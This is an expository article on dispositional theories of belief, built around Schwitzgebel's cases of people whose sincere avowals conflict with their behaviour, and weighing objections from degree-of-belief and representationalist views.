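# Dispositional accounts of belief and what people believe and value when their words and actions conflict

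## What is the puzzle when people act against what they sincerely say?

In the philosophy of mind, a dispositional account of belief holds that believing something consists in having certain tendencies. For example, a person who believes that it will rain tends to take an umbrella, to say "yes" when asked about rain, and to feel surprised if the day stays dry. The main competing theory treats a belief as something stored in the mind. The choice of theory usually makes little difference to who counts as believing what, but it matters for people who sincerely say one thing and live as though they thought another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel used three such people to argue that the question of whether someone believes something sometimes has no plain yes-or-no answer. The same difficulty arises over what people want and value.

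### Belief, judgment and avowal

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most English speakers do, to cover anything a person takes to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes mundane examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. In everyday talk, "I believe that" often signals either faith-like conviction or doubt, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out in *Belief* (2025), but the philosophical term implies neither. It also concerns believing *that* something is so, which William Alston distinguishes from believing *in* something, such as acupuncture.

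People ordinarily explain actions by citing beliefs together with desires. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares the beer belief with a more important one, that men and women are intellectually equal. The beer belief shows itself in a few ways (going to the fridge, answering "yes", being surprised at an empty shelf), and someone who shows one usually shows the others. The belief about men and women shows itself in far more ways, and these can conflict. A man may defend equality passionately in a debate and still feel surprised when a woman says something intelligent in a meeting. Most of the beliefs people care about are of this second kind. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, gives as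 one of his own the belief that his children's happiness matters far more than their academic or financial success, which is much more important to him than his belief that his car is in Lot 30.

Belief is one kind of *attitude*, a mental state directed at a claim or a thing. Different attitudes can have the same object. For example, one person doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years, another hopes it will, and a third has never questioned it. Wanting and valuing are also attitudes. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, uses the term broadly enough to include trusting a particular person and hating jazz.

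A *disposition* is a tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits in a dry cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina is asleep, as long as she would run one under some conditions. People likewise keep their beliefs when they are not thinking about them. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought seldom crosses his mind, but nobody would say he stops believing it when he does his taxes or goes to bed.

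A *judgment*, the conscious act of endorsing a claim, does come and go. When a colleague walks in wearing a plaid tie, Harry judges that plaid ties are hideous. His judgment happens at a particular time, as a jog does. We find out whether someone is jogging by looking at what she is doing now, but Schwitzgebel observes that finding out what she believes is nothing like that. Many philosophers call a judgment an "occurrent belief", meaning a belief at the front of the mind. This convenient label makes it easy to assume that anyone who makes the judgment has the belief, which is the point in dispute.

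An *avowal* is a sincere statement of what one believes or wants. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that nobody can sincerely assert a claim without believing it. Defining sincerity this way would settle the puzzle too early, because sincere people would always believe what they say. Schwitzgebel therefore recommends using the everyday notion of sincerity and leaving open whether it requires belief.

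Usually the lasting state follows the event at once. Someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as chair of his department. He accepts it, and a whole set of tendencies changes with no further effort: he will take questions about his file to John, put forms in John's box, and go to the chair's office when he wants to find John. He thinks we ought to find this more astonishing than we do. (He also admits to having set off for the chair's office, the day before, to look for Georgia.)

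### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

In three characters whom Schwitzgebel invented, the rest of the person fails to follow the judgment.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence more closely than most of her colleagues, finds the case for equal intelligence compelling, and has often defended it coherently and passionately. The view fits her wider politics, and openly racist remarks shock her. Yet on the first day of class, some students seem brighter to her than others, and the Black students never do. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a Black student than from a white or Asian student, although her Black students make such comments just as often. This bias affects her grading and how she guides discussion. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black applicant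 is intelligent than that a white one is. She also expects less wit from a Black cashier. Juliet may know all this about herself and want to change. She sometimes tries to interpret Black students' comments generously, but nobody can stay that vigilant all day, and her efforts sometimes become condescending, which reflects the same assumption she is trying to overcome.

In an example from Schwitzgebel, Kaipeng has been studying the Stoics and is now persuaded that death is not bad. He can recite their arguments, and he fully accepts them each time he goes through them. Yet he mostly behaves like a man who thinks death is bad. He trembles on the battlefield, partly but not only from fear of pain. When a good person dies he feels regret, and not entirely for the sake of those who have lost her company. He takes steps to avoid his own death, not wholly out of duty. A consistent Stoic could dread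 pain, pity the bereaved and stay alive for duty's sake, but those motives don't fully explain Kaipeng's reactions.

Ben reads an email informing him that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. He realizes immediately that he will have to take another route. The next morning he drives toward the bridge anyway and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. The morning after, he does it again. Ben is thirty, so his age does not explain the lapses. He also plans as if the bridge were open. He forgets to allow extra time for the longer drive, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning because it does not occur to him that his new route goes right past the shop.

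Ben's case is a useful check on the other two because it involves no moral judgment and little emotion. Someone who finds Juliet's conduct repellent may be tempted to deny her the egalitarian belief as a kind of punishment, but nobody is tempted to punish Ben. People might also describe his case in conflicting ways. His wife might say, "You know the bridge is closed", while Ben might say he forgot, and forgetting something hardly seems compatible with knowing it. Schwitzgebel thinks Ben knows all along. He suggests that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, and that one can have the capacity to get something right without reliably tending to use it. Most epistemologists would disagree, because they think knowing something requires believing it.

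### Lying, doubt and changes of mind

Juliet's case would not be puzzling if she were lying or deceiving herself. She is not lying, because she endorses equality privately as well as aloud, with a feeling of complete conviction. She need not be deceiving herself either, since she may be quite aware of how she reacts.

Being unsure about racial equality does not seem to explain Juliet's behavior. Philosophers and economists often represent confidence as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and tie the number to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a confidence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. A person with middling confidence in racial equality would presumably hedge both in seminars and on hiring committees. Juliet argues without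 hedging, then demands more proof from Black applicants than from white ones, and it is hard to see what single level of confidence would predict both.

Juliet's sincere judgment and her behavior can conflict at the same moment, so a change of mind does not explain her case. She might agree with a Black student's essay defending intellectual equality while giving it a lower mark than it deserves. By contrast, someone who thinks one thing on Monday and another on Thursday may be easy to describe on each day. Ben comes closest to changing back and forth. Schwitzgebel allows that all of Ben's dispositions may be in line for a moment as he reads the email, but they do not stay that way.

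Weakness of will resembles these cases more closely. A weak-willed person does what she judges it would be better not to do, such as smoking another cigarette. Some weak-willed people have no divided belief. A smoker may expect the harm, plan around it, and smoke anyway because she wants to. But Schwitzgebel thinks other cases do belong with Juliet's, because the "weak" responses are widespread and include inferences and particular judgments that assume what the person disavows. Kaipeng also differs from a man who merely flinches because his responses are this broad. One could dismiss a tremor as a reflex, but regret over a friend's death is harder to explain that way.

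### Two jobs for one word

With those explanations set aside, the difficulty is in the concept of belief itself. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Jack Marley-Payne writes that philosophers have long connected belief with both speech and action, and that cases of conflict show only one of these connections can be part of what belief is. Some choice is unavoidable, but the cases don't require a conclusion this strong, since both connections might be part of belief and a person might satisfy only one of them.

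According to Schwitzgebel, the trouble arises because we attribute beliefs for two purposes. We do it to report what a person would say, almost as if quoting her, and to predict and explain what she does. When a student believes that class starts at 2 p.m., she will give that time to anyone who asks, and if she wants to attend she will try to be there then. The same attribution serves both purposes, so we have no reason to distinguish them. But an attribution that accurately reports what Juliet would say is a poor way to predict and explain what she does.

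What philosophers make of her depends partly on what they think belief is. The main theories are these:

- On a *dispositional* theory, to believe something is to have the pattern of dispositions characteristic of people who believe it, whatever goes on inside the head to produce that pattern.
- On a *representational* theory, to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays the right causal role, for instance one that memory supplies when it is relevant to reasoning.
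- On a *functional* theory, what makes a state a belief is its typical causes and effects: perception and inference bring it about, and together with desires it brings about action.
- On an *interpretationist* theory, to believe something is to behave in a pattern that an observer can best make sense of by attributing that belief.

The four theories overlap. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, was also a functionalist, and one can regard a dispositional theory as a functional theory that counts only a state's effects, not its causes. Schwitzgebel rejects representationalism but estimates that it is probably the dominant view. None of the four theories by itself settles whether Juliet has the belief, because she fits only part of the pattern or causal role that each describes. Schwitzgebel concludes that she is an in-between case, and that it is not quite right to say either that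 she has the belief or that she lacks it. Other philosophers hold that she believes what she sincerely says, that she believes the opposite, that she believes both, or that she alternates between the two.

### Why the answer matters

This conflict matters first for prediction. What Juliet says is a good guide to which side she will take in a debate, but her grading is a better guide for a Black student deciding whether to take her class. Schwitzgebel borrows the philosopher Frank Ramsey's image of beliefs as the maps by which we steer, and Ben is steering by an out-of-date one. An observer who credited him only with the belief that the bridge is closed would wrongly expect him to take another route.

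Praise and blame divide along similar lines. Aaron Zimmerman, a philosopher who thinks belief follows what people sincerely say, points out that it would be misplaced to call someone like Ben ignorant or to try to argue him out of his mistake. That seems right, because Ben needs a reminder more than an argument. But Schwitzgebel replies that Ben can fairly criticize himself afterwards for stupidly thinking that the bridge was still open. Juliet deserves credit for how she weighed the research, but not for deep-set egalitarian convictions. If sincere endorsement were enough for belief, she could establish that she has no racist beliefs by consulting her opinions, without looking at her grade book. Schwitzgebel regards this as a strong practical reason against defining belief that way. But this reason concerns which definition does more good, so it may not persuade someone who thinks the nature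 of belief is a matter of plain fact.

Finding out what someone wants is harder still. Schwitzgebel, using himself as an example, says that he values family over work, and whenever he considers the question, being a good father seems to him vastly more important than writing a few more essays. Yet he leaves for work early and comes home late. On family vacations his mind wanders to philosophy, and his growing prestige elates him more than his son's successes at school. Suppose a friend wanted to do him a favor and could arrange either a free month with his family or a free month for research. He would presumably ask for the month with his family, even though his behavior suggests that he wants the month for research.

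Psychologists mostly study values by asking people about them. One standard questionnaire, the Short Schwartz's Value Survey, has people rate how important various goods are to them, including power, which it glosses as social power, authority and wealth. Schwitzgebel considers this an excellent method if valuing something is a matter of what one sincerely endorses. If it is also a matter of how one lives, he doubts that people know their own values well enough to report them. But observing behavior also leaves things out. If a man sincerely says "family comes first" but works long hours, a record of those hours would omit the judgment he reaches every time he thinks about his family. It would also omit the commitment he makes by voicing that judgment. Schwitzgebel, following several earlier philosophers, argues that an avowal is partly a commitment to bring one's habits and feelings into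 line with one's words. The man's statement may therefore be a fairly good description of what he is trying to become, even if it describes his week poorly.

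## How does the dispositional account work, and when is a case in-between?

Modern dispositional accounts of belief start with the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle described what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tells herself and others so without hesitating, agrees when others say it, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents, and warns other skaters. Ryle called this kind of disposition "multi-track", meaning a tendency to do many kinds of things.

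Other philosophers have replaced Ryle's list with a single formula. Ruth Marcus holds that to believe something is to act, in the right circumstances, as if it were true. David Hunter holds that it is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Schwitzgebel suggests thinking of this kind of belief as a disposition with one very wide track. These formulas are easier to state than Ryle's list, but they don't settle whether Juliet believes the races are intellectually equal. She acts as if they were equal when she argues and as if they were unequal when she grades, so she has only part of the belief, whether it has one wide track or many narrow ones.

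### The dispositional stereotype

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) built his version of the dispositional account on stereotypes. By a stereotype he means a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with a thing, which need not be insulting or even accurate. Stripes and four legs are part of the stereotype of a tiger, but a three-legged tiger is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one.

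In a *dispositional stereotype*, all the properties are dispositions. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person, for example, includes getting angry at small provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight, and showing frustration quickly. To be hot-tempered is just to match this stereotype, and Schwitzgebel thinks belief works in much the same way.

He sorts the dispositions in a belief's stereotype into three kinds. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, his *behavioral* dispositions include saying so and going to the fridge when he wants a beer. His *phenomenal* dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise if he opens the fridge and finds no beer. His *cognitive* dispositions are tendencies to enter mental states that are not wholly a matter of conscious experience, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Some dispositions combine these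 kinds. For example, searching the fridge anxiously when the beer seems to have run out can be both behavioral and phenomenal.

The account differs from earlier dispositional theories mainly by including phenomenal dispositions. Those earlier theories often aimed to translate all talk about minds into talk about behavior. Roderick Chisholm showed why this translation fails. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes. He will go to the station only if he wants to pick her up and has a fair idea of how to get there, so we can't say what his belief disposes him to do without mentioning his other beliefs and desires. Galen Strawson raised a related problem by imagining "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them.

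Schwitzgebel can accept both points. The weather watchers still have the thoughts and feelings that go with their beliefs. And he wants to know when we can say that a particular person believes a particular thing, not to get rid of talk about the mind, so he can mention her other attitudes in the answer without circularity.

Nobody could write out a whole stereotype, because the list of dispositions has no natural end, and there are far too many possible beliefs to write a stereotype for each. But we could easily say how someone who believed that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard would tend to act, even if no one has ever considered that belief. People differ over what belongs in a stereotype, but they mostly agree about its central parts, just as they mostly agree about what a typical chair looks like. The blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows that scientists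 might construct the stereotype instead of taking it from common sense.

### Matching the stereotype

On this account, to believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". A person always counts as having the belief if she has all of the dispositions in the stereotype, and never does if she has none. Between these extremes, attributing the belief is more appropriate the more of the dispositions she has and the more central they are.

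No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. The best candidate for a sufficient one is the disposition to feel agreement when you say a sentence silently to yourself. But people sometimes feel this about sentences they don't really understand, and self-deceived people may feel it about claims they don't quite believe.

What counts as "appropriate" depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it for a test, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims are religious refugees, warriors or American natives. If we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, we can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. If we want to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there, we would be wrong to attribute that belief to her. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the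 best short description of it changes.

This leaves a lot to the judgment of the person attributing the belief. Two people with somewhat different stereotypes might disagree about what a third person believes without either being mistaken. Schwitzgebel accepts this and thinks it is a superficial kind of relativism, because the facts about the third person's dispositions are the same whoever describes them.

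### Excuses and their limits

Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a thirsty guest, or even deny having any, because he is stingy. His wish to keep the beer is an *excusing condition*, a circumstance that explains why a disposition did not show without counting against the person's having the attitude. A threat or a blackout can also excuse Joe. Some circumstances excuse him only partly. If Joe knows that his fridge is packed with Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in his fridge.

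Without excusing conditions, the account would misclassify some believers. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, describes a skater who has about half of the dispositions on Ryle's list. He tells himself that the ice is thin, skates warily and shudders, but he doesn't warn anyone or object when people call the ice safe. A plausible explanation is that he is sure the ice is thin and would love to see someone fall through. Simply counting his dispositions would wrongly make him a half-believer, but the missing ones are excused because acting on them would spoil his fun. Rowbottom offers the case as an objection, but grants that Schwitzgebel's treatment of excusing conditions deals with it.

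If we accepted every excuse, we could defend any attribution of belief. Someone could insist that Juliet fully believes in racial equality and blame each low grade on tiredness or a badly organized essay. Someone else could insist that she fully believes the opposite and explain away her arguments as a wish to fit in with her colleagues. Schwitzgebel says, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the attribution less useful.

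He also gives a rough test for excuses, which is to ask how wide a range of circumstances the person is likely to deviate in and how much those deviations matter. When Joe keeps quiet at gunpoint, we expect him to act like someone with beer in his fridge as soon as the gunman leaves. But if he denies having beer when he has understood the question and has no reason to lie, we expect him to deviate in other ways too. He might buy more beer on the way home. The natural conclusion then is that he doesn't realize the beer is there.

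The same test separates Juliet from a man who trembles on a high glass floor, an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. Schwitzgebel thinks the man still believes the floor will hold him, because his deviation is narrow and arguably excused. Juliet deviates in class, on hiring committees, in shops and in what she concludes about particular people. Those conclusions matter a good deal to her students and the people she interviews.

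How far a deviation spreads is a matter of fact, which we can check by waiting for the gunman to leave and seeing what Joe does. The test is therefore not empty, though a critic could complain that it is circular and that we excuse Joe only because we have already decided what he believes. Schwitzgebel admits that he has no firm rule, and that saying "excuse the deviations that don't threaten the generalization" adds very little. He compares the problem to the claim that rivers erode the outside bank at a bend, which is true unless the river is frozen, the bank is made of something that doesn't erode, and so on through a list of exceptions that no one can complete either.

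### Why some cases must be in-between

If there are limits on excuses, some people will have part of a stereotype and no excuse for lacking the rest. As Schwitzgebel points out, only a strange law of nature could prevent this, because everyone with enough of the dispositions to be a serious candidate for the belief would have to have all the unexcused ones. It is much more likely that people range from having all of the dispositions to having none, with many mixtures in between and no sharp line. "Believes" would then be a vague word, like "tall". A careful speaker who is asked whether a man of five foot eleven is tall gives his height instead of answering yes or no.

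Words for broad patterns of behavior are vague in a more complicated way. Villia, for example, is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's computer is almost always stable, but it tends to crash after a print job. He can tell his son that it's stable enough for games on a flight, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't stable. A careful general description would say when the computer is likely to crash instead of calling it stable or unstable.

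An in-between case is therefore indeterminate even to someone who knows all the person's dispositions, just as someone who knows exactly when a computer crashes has nothing left to find out about whether it is "really" stable. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she sincerely denies that he has a drug problem, while criticizing a friend whose daughter has one. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back. Schwitzgebel holds that once we know all this, there is no further fact about what Geraldine believes "underneath it all". Representationalists can reply that there is a further fact, namely whether she has the right representation stored in her mind. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional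 stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute that in-between cases give dispositional accounts an advantage.

People find it hard to leave such questions open. If a woman sometimes loves ice cream and sometimes detests it, for no apparent reason, we want to know whether she "really" likes it. Schwitzgebel suggests that this is because stereotypes include our expectations about how people ought to think, feel and act, and we put pressure on people to meet them. The pressure is useful because we can predict very little about someone whose attitudes follow no familiar pattern, and talking about beliefs would be of little use if most people were like Geraldine.

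Saying that Juliet neither believes nor fails to believe that the races are equal may sound like a contradiction. Schwitzgebel is willing to give up the rule that every statement is either true or false. For people who want to keep the rule, he suggests saying instead that it is false that Juliet believes the races are equal, false that she believes they are not, and true that she "in-between believes" each. This doesn't get rid of the vagueness, because there will also be unclear cases between believing something and in-between believing it.

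### Scoring Juliet

The table illustrates how context affects the answer. It lists ten dispositions from the stereotype for believing that the races are intellectually equal. Each has one weight for predicting what Juliet will do in a debate and another for predicting how she will grade. Each set of weights adds up to 100. The numbers are invented for illustration, and Schwitzgebel does not use any.

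| Disposition | Kind | Does Juliet have it? | Weight for a debate | Weight for grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the races are equal when someone asks | Behavioral | Yes | 20 | 2 |
| Argues for equality when someone disputes it | Behavioral | Yes | 30 | 2 |
| Feels convinced when she considers the claim | Phenomenal | Yes | 15 | 3 |
| Feels shocked by openly racist remarks | Phenomenal | Yes | 10 | 3 |
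| Concludes from the research that the races are equal | Cognitive | Yes | 15 | 5 |
| Finds that Black students look as bright as others on the first day | Phenomenal | No | 2 | 15 |
| Feels no extra surprise when a Black student is insightful | Phenomenal | No | 2 | 20 |
| Gives Black students the grades they deserve | Behavioral | No | 2 | 40 |
| Needs no extra evidence that a Black applicant is intelligent | Cognitive | No | 2 | 5 |
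| Expects as much wit from a Black cashier as from a white one | Cognitive | No | 2 | 5 |

The weights of Juliet's dispositions add up to 90 for the debate and 15 for grading. Someone choosing speakers for the debate can reasonably say that she believes it, while a Black student choosing classes can reasonably say that she doesn't, even if they agree about every row of the table.

Schwitzgebel points out that people can depart from a stereotype along many dimensions, so a single number is often inadequate to describe their state. Suppose we score people by counting each disposition equally, without regard to anyone's purposes. Juliet gets 50. So does a man with the opposite profile, who argues in seminars that the races are unequal but treats everyone he meets without bias. A third person, who is unsure and has each disposition to a middling extent, also gets 50. The three would behave very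 differently in a debate and in a classroom, even though their scores are the same.

The neutral score also depends on how we divide up the list. If we split the row about grades into three rows, for essays, exams and class participation, Juliet has five dispositions out of twelve, and her score drops from 50 to about 42, although nothing about her has changed. This is a version of another objection from Rowbottom. Schwitzgebel says that it is more appropriate to attribute a belief to someone who has a greater proportion of the dispositions in the stereotype. Rowbottom asks how anyone could measure this proportion, or even make sense of it, if the list has no end.

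I think the objection succeeds against a literal reading of "proportion", but the account doesn't need one. We can tell that one man is more hot-tempered than another without counting all the ways of losing one's temper. The drawback is that some comparisons will have no answer. For example, there may be no fact about whether Juliet or the man with the opposite profile comes closer to believing in equality.

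### Could degrees of belief do the same job?

Rowbottom's main complaint is that we can already describe in-between states with degrees of belief, or numerical levels of confidence. He doesn't object to the states themselves. No fixed degree of belief fits Juliet, but he points out that a person's degree of belief can depend on her background information.

Ellen, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, is a good test of this idea. She is twenty and took four years of Spanish in high school. If you ask her whether all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, she cheerfully says yes. But she has come across words like "anarquista", which are masculine when they refer to a man, and she uses them correctly. If one of them came to mind, she would no longer agree that all such nouns are feminine, but usually none does. Let *p* be the claim about Spanish nouns, *B₁* the information Ellen has in mind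 when no exceptions occur to her, and *B₂* the same information with "anarquista" added. In Rowbottom's notation, D(*p*, *B₁*) might be close to 1 while D(*p*, *B₂*) is 0. There is nothing mysterious about having both of these degrees of belief. He suggests that in-between believing may just be having a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context, a view he later developed in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*

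In the later paper, he also argues that degrees of belief can be dispositions. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's degree of belief with the betting odds she would accept as fair. Frank Ramsey described it more broadly as the extent to which we are prepared to act on the belief. So a philosopher can accept that belief is dispositional and still use numbers to describe it. The dispute is over whether one number can describe enough of a person's dispositions.

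A dispositional account can describe partial confidence when a person's dispositions weaken together. Suppose Joe is only 75 percent sure that he has beer. He tells his guest, "Let me check", he won't be very surprised to find none, and he doesn't make many plans that depend on having it. Schwitzgebel counts low confidence like this as one common pattern of deviation from a stereotype. But he doesn't think we can turn every such number into a yes or a no. He thinks saying that someone with 0.55 confidence in a claim really believes it is as artificial as saying that a color that is 55 percent yellow, 25 percent blue and 20 percent red is really yellow.

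Ellen is quite confident in one kind of situation and would be quite confident of the opposite in another, so her dispositions don't weaken together. She already knew the word "anarquista", so she learns nothing new when it comes to mind. Rowbottom can handle this by giving her a different number for each kind of situation, but the resulting list is close to a description of her dispositions in another notation.

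Even a list like this will leave something out if a person's dispositions conflict within a single situation, as Juliet's do when she agrees with a Black student's essay on equality but undergrades it. Her degree of belief at that moment would have to be high to explain her agreement and low to explain the grade. Rowbottom replies that people can be wrong about their own degrees of belief, so Juliet may feel sure of equality when her degree of belief is low. That is possible, but if her degree of belief follows only her grading, we need something else to describe her conviction.

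He also doubts that feelings are a good guide to belief, citing Ramsey's remark that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". This is a good objection to measuring belief by the strength of a feeling, but most of the feelings in Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are of another kind. Someone who takes it for granted that there is beer in the fridge has no strong feelings about it, but is still surprised when there isn't any.

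Forgetting is another case that a single degree of confidence describes badly. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the phone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. Just after he moved, he could recite it easily. Later it took some effort, and sometimes he couldn't recall it. By the time he wrote the paper, he needed a prompt. He expected that he would eventually only be able to pick the number out of a set of options, and that in ten years he might have forgotten it completely. His confidence didn't fall smoothly. At the same stage of forgetting, he might be very confident of the number with one prompt and have no idea of it with another.

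Rowbottom discusses a similar example, in which Schwitzgebel slowly forgets the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall from him in his freshman year. Rowbottom points out that even then, Schwitzgebel would have forgotten the name if he had been blind drunk. If forgetting in some circumstances makes a belief in-between, he says, then all beliefs are in-between. Excusing conditions seem to answer this objection, because being very drunk is much like blacking out, and a student too drunk to remember his neighbor's name at midnight will remember it the next day.

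Rowbottom also suggests that an intact memory might become impossible to reach at a particular moment, and that the belief might disappear then. This could happen in some cases, but the phone number doesn't seem to be one of them. Whether Schwitzgebel can recall the number depends on the prompt, and the prompts stop working one after another. To name the moment when he lost the belief, we would have to choose one of these prompts as the one that mattered.

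## Is belief a stored representation instead?

Representationalists explain differently how Schwitzgebel lost his belief about the phone number. On a simple version of their theory, he had the belief for as long as his memory stored the number, regardless of which prompts still helped him recall it. His dispositions were effects of the belief and evidence for it, much as a fever is an effect of an infection. Listing them all would therefore not explain what the belief was.

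### The belief box

Philosophers often explain this theory with the picture of a "belief box", which Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Jerry Fodor developed. In this picture, the mind has one box for beliefs and another for desires, and each holds sentences in an inner language. Joe believes that there is beer in the fridge if "There is beer in the fridge" is in his belief box, and he wants there to be beer in the fridge if the same sentence is in his desire box. The boxes stand for ways of using a sentence. Joe reasons from the sentences in his belief box and tries to make the ones in his desire box true.

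The picture explains how people can believe, doubt and hope for the same thing. It also explains why someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually think that the mouse sees the tiger, since she builds both thoughts from the same parts. It explains how a reader can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did. She has two representations and doesn't know that they represent the same man.

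Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum use these points against Schwitzgebel in *Against dispositionalism* (2017). They argue that a dispositionalist can describe such facts but can't explain them. A dispositionalist can say that the reader is disposed to give different answers about "Twain" and "Clemens", but that is the fact that needs explaining. Dispositions also don't seem to have parts that people could rearrange into new thoughts.

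### Storage and access

If a sentence is either in the belief box or not, Juliet and Ben look like a problem for representationalists. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the box was never meant as a picture of memory. They think people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could keep believing all three as long as he didn't consider them together.

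On this view, Juliet has an egalitarian belief in one fragment, which guides what she says and plans, and a racist belief in another, which guides her quicker reactions. Ben has stored the news about the bridge but fails to retrieve it in the morning. When someone forgets something, the representation may still be stored but hard to retrieve. Access comes in degrees, because representations differ in how many mental systems can use them, how much effort that takes, and under how many conditions it is possible. It is hard to say when someone stopped believing that a friend's name was Konstantin, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is because the story leaves out facts that a memory test could reveal.

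Moore and Botterill agree that Konstantin's case is about access, but they explain other cases differently. Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates. Moore and Botterill think he has two conflicting beliefs. In Ben and Juliet, they think a conscious belief conflicts with information that only lower-level systems can use. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object but still steer around it. Unlike Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, they doubt that Juliet's lower-level state is the same kind of thing as her conscious belief.

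They also concede that a representation might affect only one mental system, and only once in a lifetime, and they see no need for a rule about how much influence makes it something the person "really believes". This answers the charge that representationalists must always say either that someone believes something or that she doesn't. But it also means that finding the representation doesn't settle what the person believes. We still have to ask how widely the information guides her, which is close to what Schwitzgebel would ask.

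### Content and stereotypes

Moore and Botterill also argue that most beliefs have no dispositional stereotype to match. Like Chisholm, they start from the fact that a belief leads to action only together with other attitudes. Socrates believed that the cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. They sort beliefs by how regularly they combine with desires:

- Some beliefs have *customary* effects. Most people who think it is raining want to stay dry, so they take an umbrella.
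- Some beliefs have *variable* effects. Someone who believes that it is 6:30 a.m. may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to catch a train, and she would do something else again on a battlefield.
- Some beliefs have only *remote* connections with what people want. It is hard to say what believing that Napoleon died on St. Helena disposes anyone to do, apart from saying so when asked, and even then she must want to be informative.

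They complain that dispositionalists always take their examples from the customary group. Even the example of believing there is beer in the fridge depends on shared tastes, because someone who thought alcohol contaminated a home might throw the beer out.

The complaint about Napoleon leaves out some of the dispositions that Schwitzgebel counts. Someone with this belief will tend to conclude that Napoleon died on an island, and to be surprised if a guide in Paris shows her a room and says he died there. These tendencies depend on her other beliefs, which Schwitzgebel's account allows.

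A harder question is where stereotypes come from. In the case of Ed's custard-filled bowling ball, we presumably work out how a believer would act from what the belief is about and what people usually want. If so, we understand the content of a belief before we know its stereotype, which is a real problem for anyone who thinks the stereotype comes first. But it doesn't follow that the believer has a sentence about custard in his head.

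In *Phenomenal Dispositions*, Henry Ian Schiller makes a narrower objection, aimed at philosophers who think that all mental content comes from conscious experience. They have to explain how a sleeping person's beliefs can be about anything, and many answer that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it. On that view, Schiller points out, anyone who believes something would judge it to be true if the thought occurred to her.

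In his counterexample, Tom always rides a stationary bike at his university's gym and then walks to his office, unlocks the door and eats an energy bar. Today he leaves his keys in the bike's cupholder and sets off as usual. Schiller says that Tom believes the keys are in his pocket, because he is intentionally doing something that he knows he can't finish without them. But Schiller also intends the case to be one where Tom would judge that the keys are *not* in his pocket if he considered the question.

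Some people will prefer to say that Tom has forgotten his keys and has no belief about his pocket. Even if Schiller is right, the case is a weak objection to Schwitzgebel, who treats the disposition to judge as one disposition among many and could describe Tom as he describes Ben. It is a stronger objection to views on which a person's judgments determine what she believes.

### How beliefs change

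Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the best evidence against dispositionalism comes from experiments in social psychology. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a task designed to be boring. They then paid each person either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 reported liking the task more than those paid $20 did.

If rewards simply made people like things, the $20 group should have liked the task more. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, an unpleasant state people enter when their beliefs conflict. Someone who lied for $1 lacked the good reason that $20 provided, so she had to reconcile the lie with her belief that she was a good person. She could do this by coming to believe that the task was fun.

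Something similar seems to happen after a choice. A man ranks twelve Billy Joel albums and then chooses between the ones in sixth and seventh place. When he ranks them again, the album he chose tends to go up and the other down. Even people with amnesia who can't form new explicit memories show the effect, so conscious reasoning about the choice can't be the whole explanation. But this design can't rule out that the man liked the chosen album slightly better all along, in which case his choice would predict the second ranking without having changed his preferences.

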